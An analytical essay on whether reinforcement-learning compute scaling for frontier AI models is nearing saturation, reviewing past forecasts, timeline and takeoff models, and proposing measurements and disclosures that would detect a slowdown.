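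Longer thinking explains part of the recent rise. Several of the latest records belong to OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more compute for each answer. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points above GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points above GPT-5.5. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the record rose by 16.5 points a year, while the scores of OpenAI's standard models rose by 12.2. The 3.0-point gap is about as large as the margin of error on either score, so this is a rough estimate of how much longer thinking contributed.

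The jump from o1 to o3 gives another check on how much RL compute alone could have done. o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1 and scored 4.4 points higher. At that rate, the 24-point gain from o1 to Astra would take about 350,000 times as much RL compute. If o1 used as much as R1-Zero, 3 × 10²² FLOP, Astra would have needed about 10²⁸ FLOP. That is more than twice what the largest runs would have used by September 2026 if compute had grown fourfold a year from Grok 3. If o1 instead used as much as Erdil's older estimate for R1, Astra would have needed over 50 times as much as those runs.

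So larger base models, better tasks and methods, or longer answers probably produced some of the gain. The calculation isn't decisive, because an error of two points in the o1 and o3 scores would change the result greatly. If the true gain was 6 points, Astra would have needed only about 11,000 times more RL compute than o1, which OpenAI might have afforded.

The public record is good evidence that RL and longer answers together can greatly improve an existing base model. It doesn't show how many of the 14 points a year came from growth in RL compute, and predicting the effect of catch-up would require that number.

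### Which forecasts were precise enough to test

Erdil took the most risk, giving a number and a deadline for each benchmark and listing tasks that AI agents would and wouldn't manage by the end of 2025. He expected them, for example, to book a restaurant through a website but not to play most of the year's new video games from start to finish. His errors are easy to find because he was specific. Barnett also defined his forecast carefully, down to the time allowed for each theorem, and Nesov put a limit on the size of the boost in a measure that METR publishes.

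Josh You gave a growth rate and a date for compute, but companies keep secret the figures needed to check them. He said only that a slowdown might happen, so neither fast nor slow progress could prove him wrong about it. That caution was fair given how little he knew. Amodei gave amounts without a date, and SemiAnalysis predicted faster progress without saying how much faster.

Ord set no threshold for "jump", "a bit of slowdown" or "appreciable slowing". He came closest to a testable claim about scaling in February 2026, when he guessed that adding compute would boost progress about half as much as before. To check that, we would need to know how much compute developers used for each new model, but OpenAI has disclosed only a minimum number of chips for Astra.

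## What the runway does to AI timelines and takeoff forecasts

A timeline forecast predicts when AI will reach a milestone, such as doing all of a company's programming. How much the end of fast RL growth changes a forecast depends on the forecaster's method. Forecasters who extend a trend have to choose between the pace of progress since 2024 and the slower pace before it. Those who model the inputs to progress have to estimate how much compute developers will have and how much it will help. Some forecasters also expect AI to take over AI research, which could make up for slower compute growth, but a shortage of compute could also limit that research.

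### How far a milestone moves

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ECI is rising by 15 points a year, close to its recent pace, and a milestone lies 30 points away. Suppose also that growth in RL compute then falls from 3 orders of magnitude a year to 0.6, while everything else continues as before. If RL's gains are log-linear in compute, its contribution to progress falls by 80%.

| Share of progress from growth in RL compute | Fall in overall pace | Points per year | Years to gain 30 points | Years to gain 60 points |
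|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 16% | 12.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 40% | 32% | 10.2 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| 60% | 48% | 7.8 | 3.8 | 7.7 |

The delay depends on how much of the distance remains when the slowdown starts. If fast growth lasts one more year, the first 15 points are gained on schedule and only the remaining 15 take longer. In the 40% case, the nearer milestone is then 2.5 years away instead of 2.9.

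The delay could also be zero. If RL compute caught up before developers trained the latest models, the current pace already includes the slowdown, so a forecaster who subtracted it would count it twice.

### A model that extends time horizons

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes one of the most detailed timeline models. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extends METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such a system needs, then simulates how quickly growth in training compute and better software will supply it.

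The model divides a company's compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders, but it doesn't model RL separately from pretraining. A commenter objected that the recent acceleration might be temporary, because developers were scaling expensive methods from a very low base. One of the model's authors replied that their uncertainty about the current doubling time covers this possibility. The author's median estimate was 5.5 months, longer than the roughly four months seen in the newest models.

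That choice allows for some slowdown, but a single slower rate differs from a fast period followed by a slow one. Suppose time horizons double every four months for one more year and every seven months after that. Leaving aside the model's other adjustments, a steady 5.5-month doubling time would underestimate time horizons for the first 33 months and overestimate them from then on.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, considered whether the acceleration might be an early sign of superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. He leaned against this because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and the theory predicts superexponential growth only for time horizons. He found it very plausible that companies had started scaling RL quickly in 2024 and would have to slow down once RL made up most of training compute. On that view, progress should return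 to its long-run rate "starting about now" (December 2025) or whenever RL reached that share. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

AI's help with research is a weaker explanation for the acceleration. One author estimated that AI was making software research only about 1.1 times as fast at the time. The commenter also pointed out that the ECI began rising faster at least 18 months before AI coding tools became useful to researchers.

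Kokotajlo's dates depend heavily on the assumed growth trend. His settings put the Automated Coder in 2029 with superexponential growth, in 2034 with plain exponential growth, and in 2030 with exponential growth at a four-month doubling time. He warned that the other settings might also need to change if growth were exponential.

The doubling time affects a forecast more when the threshold is further away, because a doubling time of seven months instead of four adds three months for every doubling needed. The model's other lead forecaster, Eli Lifland, sets the threshold at roughly 125 years of human work. That is about 14 doublings above the 16 hours METR reported for Mythos Preview, so the slower rate would add three and a half years to the forecast. Kokotajlo uses a lower threshold, partly because he thinks automating most coding requires far less than 125 years.

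The group's timelines have since become shorter, although a slowdown would suggest longer ones. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The first reason the update lists is a switch to METR's revised time horizons. A later 2026 update from the AI Futures Project shortened the group's timelines slightly more. These changes don't show that the RL explanation was wrong, because catch-up may have come later than Kokotajlo supposed.

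### Models that start from compute

Whitfill and colleagues' model depends only on total compute, so RL catch-up has no separate effect. They forecast that compute growth will later slow, which delays a one-month time horizon by four years at a 50% success rate and by seven years at 80%. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone takes longer to reach, so more of the remaining progress happens after compute growth has slowed.

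Some forecasters doubt that adjusting for inputs helps. A commenter on the AI Futures model argued that a straight line over time would have predicted progress in computer chips better than a model based on investment. If so, forecasters should expect developers to find something else to scale when RL scaling slows, as the chip industry repeatedly found new ways to shrink its circuits. Another commenter cited a 2013 study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. Production usually grew exponentially, so the two methods gave similar predictions. They would diverge if an input stopped growing at its usual rate, as would happen if RL scaling slowed.

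*Slowdown After 2028* gives the longest delays. Nesov projects that the computing power of the largest training systems will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If funding then stops growing, the next 2,000-fold increase takes about 22 years, until 2050. High-quality text also runs short around 2028. Nesov estimates that a mixture-of-experts model trained with the compute of 2028 or 2029 could need 1,400 trillion tokens. Recently disclosed training datasets contained 36 to 40 trillion, and repeating text many times works poorly.

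If pretraining became less useful, more compute would go to RL, so how well RL scales would matter more. Nesov thinks important milestones could take decades if RL doesn't produce new, general abilities and the models of about 2030 aren't already good enough. He doesn't predict that both conditions will hold. A forecaster who expects RL to keep adding abilities can accept Nesov's compute projection and still expect much faster progress.

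A commenter on the post agreed that compute growth would slow, but thought a sharp slowdown by 2029 would make progress obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. The delay would arise because developers need time to learn how to use much larger training runs, and their experiments would keep producing better algorithms for a while. On that schedule, the slowdown would change a forecast for 2030 only a little but could change one for 2035 a great deal. RL catch-up might take effect sooner because it directly limits the training runs behind each new model.

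If Ord is right, timelines could lengthen even if compute keeps growing. If growth in compute has been producing half of all progress, and adding compute now helps only half as much as before, as he guessed, the overall pace falls by a quarter and the 30-point milestone is 2.7 years away instead of 2.0. Ord sees this as one of several influences on timelines. AI-run research could still speed up progress, and a collapse in funding could slow it further.

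### Whether AI research can replace the missing compute

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI takes over AI research and progress may accelerate sharply. Sustaining the pace of improvement from o1 to o3 would require making RL 250 times more efficient every year. Human researchers are very unlikely to achieve that, but large numbers of AIs doing the research might.

The fullest recent analysis comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In simplified form, their condition is

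return to research × increase in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both roughly triple each year, which makes the return about 1. One unit of algorithmic progress is a 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency, which they estimate adds 6.5 ECI points (a tenfold improvement would add about 15). With a return of about 1, the condition holds if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

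Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per ECI point. Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Claude Code launched in February 2025. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point. The calculation assumes that AI gave no boost at the start, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think AI's contribution per point is increasing, so the condition could hold soon.

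A separate calculation by METR (2026) shows why writing code faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M, coding takes up a share β of researchers' time, and AI doesn't help with anything else, then

research speed-up = M^β

Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If half of a researcher's work is coding, research output would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Over the same 16 ECI points, output would grow by about 7% with each point.

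Both figures are below 15%, but the threshold is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then meet the condition. Two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" in a July note published by METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

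Lower returns to RL could raise the threshold. The figure of 6.5 points comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute, and assumes that better algorithms help as much as an equivalent increase in compute. If Ord is right that future compute will help half as much, and the same applies to better algorithms, the figure falls to 3.25 and the threshold rises to about 31%. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for RL remain largely unpublished, so outsiders can't check this.

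The 6.5 figure also gives a rough test of whether recent progress needed a temporary boost from RL. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the formula predicts about 16 ECI points a year. That is close to the recent pace, which suggests that catch-up needn't slow progress. But both inputs grew at similar rates before 2024, when Epoch AI estimates the ECI rose only about 8 points a year, so the match may be a coincidence.

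Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still amplify gains. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this feedback by how many points of further improvement each point leads to in the next development cycle. If that number is 0.6, a direct gain of 10 points leads to another 6, then 3.6, and so on, for a total of 25. Likewise, losing 10 points of direct gains from RL would eventually reduce the total by 25. If the number is above 1, the improvements grow from cycle to cycle, and slower growth in RL compute might only delay the acceleration.

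### Where AI research could run short

However many automated researchers there were, they would need chips to test their ideas. In the AI Futures model, faster coding helps less and less once experiments use all the available compute. Further acceleration then depends on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. If only taste were improving, each doubling of AI's research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling would be faster than the last. Lifland thinks automated researchers could also switch to work that needs fewer experiments, which is one reason he expects takeoff to be faster than in the model.

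AI systems that do research also use compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If that share keeps growing, it could leave less compute for large RL runs. The tradeoff is worthwhile if these systems find efficiency gains that outweigh the compute they use.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to work. To show how, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which

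capability = min(algorithmic quality, training compute) × training compute

Suppose that with 100 units of training compute, raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising quality to 1,000 adds nothing until compute grows too. Past algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones, which partly fits this picture. But researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because compute was growing and they were looking for such methods. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that don't need more compute.

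Improving only part of the system would speed up progress briefly before it stalled. For example, if AI researchers cut the compute needed to generate attempts to almost nothing, Microsoft AI's chips could handle about six times as many, but the compute needed to learn from them would then limit further gains.

Still, RL may be enough to start a takeoff even if it doesn't improve AI at every kind of work. It suits programming and improving algorithms because a computer can check the results. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration in which AI improves rapidly at this research but slowly at other jobs. The weak transfer in public experiments makes that outcome plausible. By contrast, Kokotajlo thinks much larger versions of current systems, trained on longer and more varied RL tasks, could automate nearly all AI research, and that this research would then lead to better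 ways to learn.

Patel finds it odd that some people expect human-level AI soon and are also enthusiastic about RL on verifiable tasks. A partial answer is that RL doesn't have to produce a human-like learner itself if, before its gains slow, it can produce an AI researcher that invents one.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about overcoming these limits. It includes economic feedback, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The simulation starts with software research already automated, so a shorter RL runway could delay the start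 of the six-year period without changing its length.

### Which forecasts change most

The runway matters least for milestones expected within about a year, since developers have already trained or planned many of the models that would reach them. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median for the Automated Coder was about 19 months away in late November 2026. If that date assumed steady progress and RL growth slowed immediately, the delay would be about four, nine or eighteen months under the three shares in the first table. The actual delay should be smaller, because he had already allowed for some slowdown.

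Forecasts that extend the recent four-month doubling time to a distant threshold are much more vulnerable to a slowdown, especially if they don't include AI speeding up research before then. In the 60% case, a milestone expected in late 2028 moves to autumn 2030. It could slip further if total compute growth slows around 2028, as Nesov expects.

The runway matters most to takeoff forecasts before AI research becomes self-sustaining. Slower RL growth could postpone that point by years, or prevent it if AI research depends on compute that is no longer growing quickly enough. Once AI research is self-sustaining, progress can keep accelerating with fixed compute for as long as the bottlenecks allow. The AI Futures model suggests that a later start would also mean a slower takeoff. One of its authors tried two different settings that delayed the Automated Coder to around the end of 2039, and each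 time, going from there to superintelligence took four years and two months. A reader had found that it took 2.7 years with a setting that made time horizons grow faster. The author thought the later takeoff was slower mainly because compute would be growing more slowly by then. Kokotajlo isn't sure the model is right about this, because a later takeoff would also start with far more chips already built.

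## Measurements that would show RL scaling saturating

RL scaling is saturating if each tenfold increase in RL compute raises scores by fewer points than the last, on tasks where the model still scores well below 100%. This definition uses compute rather than time because yearly progress can slow for other reasons.

Yearly gains can shrink without RL scaling saturating. Slower growth in compute lowers them even if each tenfold increase in compute adds as many points as before. Scores also level off when models near a benchmark's maximum, as they now have on the AIME.

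Safety pauses delay new models, which can look like a failure to improve. When OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run in August 2026, people who followed only its releases couldn't have told the delay from a disappointing run. Compute figures would distinguish the two, because a model trained after a pause should score as well as the earlier curve of scores against compute predicts, while a model trained after saturation should score lower.

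Six measurements could help to detect saturation:

| What to measure | Who could publish it | Reading that would signal saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per tenfold increase in compute within a run | The developer | Each tenfold increase adds clearly less than the one before |
| Gains between successive models on one base, at equal answer length | Outside testers, if the developer says which models share a base | Gains shrink although RL compute grows by the same factor each time |
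| The ceiling of the S-curve fitted to each new training method | Developers and academic groups | New methods reach the old ceiling sooner but don't raise it |
| Gains in untrained domains compared with gains in trained ones | Developers, or anyone who trains an open model | Untrained domains gain less and less for each point gained in trained ones |
| The share of tasks that still give a learning signal | The developer | The share keeps falling even after the developer adds harder tasks |
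| The division of compute between pretraining, RL and inference | The developer | RL's share falls although the developer has enough chips and tasks |

### Gains within a run

The training curve from a single run is the most direct evidence, but it can flatten because of problems that a developer can fix. *Predictable GRPO* lists four problems that the training score alone can't distinguish. The model may improve on its training tasks but not on new ones, its attempts at a task may all get the same score, its answers may become too similar, or its updates may become unstable. Better engineering can fix the instability, and harder tasks can make the scores vary again.

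It also matters which part of the run a curve covers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* warns that slopes measured very early in RL can be small and unpredictable, just as they can be near saturation. A short extension of a run is also a weak test of saturation. Cheng, Huang and colleagues saw their mixed run, on 48,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 programming problems, level off as they nearly doubled its compute. But a doubling is only 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic axis, so a straight line rising 12 points per tenfold increase would predict a gain of just 3.6 points. Their curves for single benchmarks were also less stable than the average across benchmarks, so one flat benchmark is weak evidence.

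The latest curves from large companies are still rising, but outsiders can't use them to calculate the gain per tenfold increase in compute. Microsoft AI changed the base model and the token limit during its run. Meta plots Muse Spark's scores against training steps, and the compute per step probably varied because the length of the model's reasoning changed. On the AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then shortened its reasoning under a penalty on thinking time, and later lengthened it again.

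### How noise affects the result

Suppose a developer trains one model at each of four levels of RL compute and gets these invented scores:

| RL compute (units) | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | |
| 10 | 44% | 12 points |
| 100 | 55% | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 60% | 5 points |

This looks like saturation, because the model's score is still far from 100% and the gains also shrink in log-odds, from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.20.

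But two runs with identical settings end with different scores. Suppose the standard deviation between such runs is 3 points, which is plausible because one question on the 30-question AIME is worth 3.3 points. Each gain is the difference between two noisy scores, so its standard deviation is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points.

The last gain is 6.5 points below the average of the first two, 11.5. In terms of the scores S at each level of compute,

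drop = 1.5 × S₁₀₀ − 0.5 × S₁ − S₁₀₀₀

and its standard deviation is 3 × √(1.5² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 5.6 points. The drop is only slightly larger than that. If the true relationship were still a straight line, chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about one time in eight.

Repeating the runs reduces the noise. With three runs at each level, the standard deviation falls to 3.2 points, so a 6.5-point drop is about two standard deviations, which is roughly the usual threshold for a significant result. But even if the true drop is 6.5 points, the measured drop would reach that threshold only about half the time with three runs at each level, and about 80% of the time with six.

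Six full sets of runs would use 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run alone. Three of the largest runs and ten at each smaller level would give the same precision with 4.1 times the compute of the largest run. A developer is unlikely to repeat its most expensive run even once, so it would have to do this experiment at a smaller scale.

The alternative is to wait for another tenfold increase in compute, which would take 20 months at fourfold annual growth. If that increase also added only 5 points, the probability of such a drop occurring by chance would fall from one in eight to about one in 26.

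Microsoft AI smooths its mathematics and programming curves by averaging the scores of three neighbouring saved versions of the model. This removes some of the jitter within a run, but it can't show how differently a second run would have turned out.

### Comparing models and methods

If two models share a base and have the same token budget, any difference between them comes from later training. Outsiders can often set the budget, but they rarely know which models share a base. The UK AI Security Institute found that newer models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better at equal token budgets, but nobody outside the companies can relate those gains to RL compute.

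OpenAI has released figures that partly make up for not knowing the base model. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist published the log-perplexity of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity is another name for pretraining loss, so lower is better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar log-perplexity. Yet GPT-5.5 scores roughly 20 points higher on the ECI, which suggests that RL, other post-training and longer answers produced most of the gap. Testing for saturation would require a third model with similar log-perplexity, as well as figures for the RL compute used on all three.

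A smaller gain on mathematics or code could also reflect a change of priorities. Epoch AI says that much of the RL work since o1 and o3 has gone into new domains rather than pushing mathematics and code as far as possible.

Comparisons of fitted ceilings also have to allow for variation between repeated runs. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, that variation means a new method would have to raise the ceiling by about 0.03 to stand out from a single run of the old one. Changing single components of the study's finished recipe barely moved the ceiling. This could mean that small changes to the algorithm were no longer helping much in that setting, but it isn't evidence that RL as a whole was saturating. A test of that would apply the best methods of late 2026 to the same base model and problems, and run them long enough to reach a plateau.

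### Whether the tasks still teach anything

If a model solves a task with probability p, *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives the chance that G attempts all get the same score, and so provide no learning signal, as

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model solves a task 1% of the time, the chance that every attempt fails is 85% with 16 attempts and 28% with 128. A developer can therefore raise the share of tasks that are useful for training by sampling more attempts per task, so measurements of that share are comparable only if they use the same number of attempts.

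When a model trains on a fixed set of problems, the share that is still useful can fall fast. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 12,000 mathematics problems. The share that the model solved on every attempt rose from almost zero to more than half within 50 steps, then settled at about 75%, which left about 3,000 useful problems. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model that gave no training signal rose from about 40% to 69%.

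Both studies also found remedies, so these measurements don't show that RL itself had saturated. *PAPO* added a score for the quality of the reasoning, which separates well-reasoned correct answers from sloppy ones, and kept the share without a signal near 44%. *Composition-RL* combined easy problems into harder ones, and 12,000 problems yield up to 144 million ordered pairs.

At large companies, filters can hide the decline. Microsoft AI drops problems that its model solves too often or too rarely, so every group in a training batch gives some signal even if most of the company's problems have become too easy for the model. The share of problems that the filter rejects as too easy would be a more useful measure.

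### Gains outside the trained domains

A gap between trained and untrained domains is a sign of saturation only if it grows as RL compute increases, because narrow training often transfers poorly from the start. The size of the gap also depends on which domain the developer leaves out. Microsoft AI found that training its model on science and mathematics helped with software engineering and tool use, but training it on software engineering and tool use didn't affect its science and mathematics.

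Few outsiders know what a leading model has trained on, so they have to look at work that is hard to turn into RL tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks its agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research tasks, which still has plenty of room to rise. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. These figures show no slowdown, but OpenAI doesn't relate them to RL compute, and it may have trained the agents on similar work.

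Naam is more pessimistic in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that AI's results on real work at OpenAI and Google fall well short of what benchmark trends predict, and that the gap is growing. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is a reason to doubt those extrapolations, but weaker evidence of saturation, because the extrapolations may simply have been too steep.

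### Where developers put their compute

OpenAI's base models have recently begun improving much faster. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

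The ECI may show no slowdown because better pretraining made up for smaller gains from RL. The timing supports this explanation but doesn't show that gains from RL have shrunk. OpenAI restarted its largest planned RL run in August, so it hasn't abandoned RL for pretraining, and a better base model can make RL more productive. A shift towards inference wouldn't clearly show this either, because Epoch AI thinks extra inference is often the cheaper choice for tasks a model can already solve.

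The acceleration itself is also uncertain. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. He also reports that OpenAI acknowledges the test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the newer tokenizer puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, so the figures understate progress between those models.

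Log-perplexity alone can't show whether RL is saturating. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's warning that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity. The measure is useful here for showing how much the base model changed between two releases.

### What companies could disclose

The most useful disclosure would be each release's RL compute and base model. Developers wouldn't have to reveal their budgets, because calculating the gain per tenfold increase in compute requires only ratios. A developer could set the RL compute of its first reasoning model at 1 and report later models as 10 or 300. These figures should include the compute used to generate attempts that the developer didn't train on.

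Training curves with labelled axes would help almost as much. The horizontal axis should show compute instead of steps and mark where the developer changed the base model, the tasks or the token limit. Testing saved versions of the model on both trained and untrained domains, all at the same token limit, would separate better reasoning from longer answers. Repeated small runs would show how much of any drop could be noise.

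Pachocki's post suggests that companies will sometimes publish such figures even when, as he acknowledged of OpenAI's numbers, they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Within about a week, Microsoft had reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base. The two figures are comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test set and the same tokenizer. To compare RL results, companies would also have to agree on a token limit and a way of counting compute.
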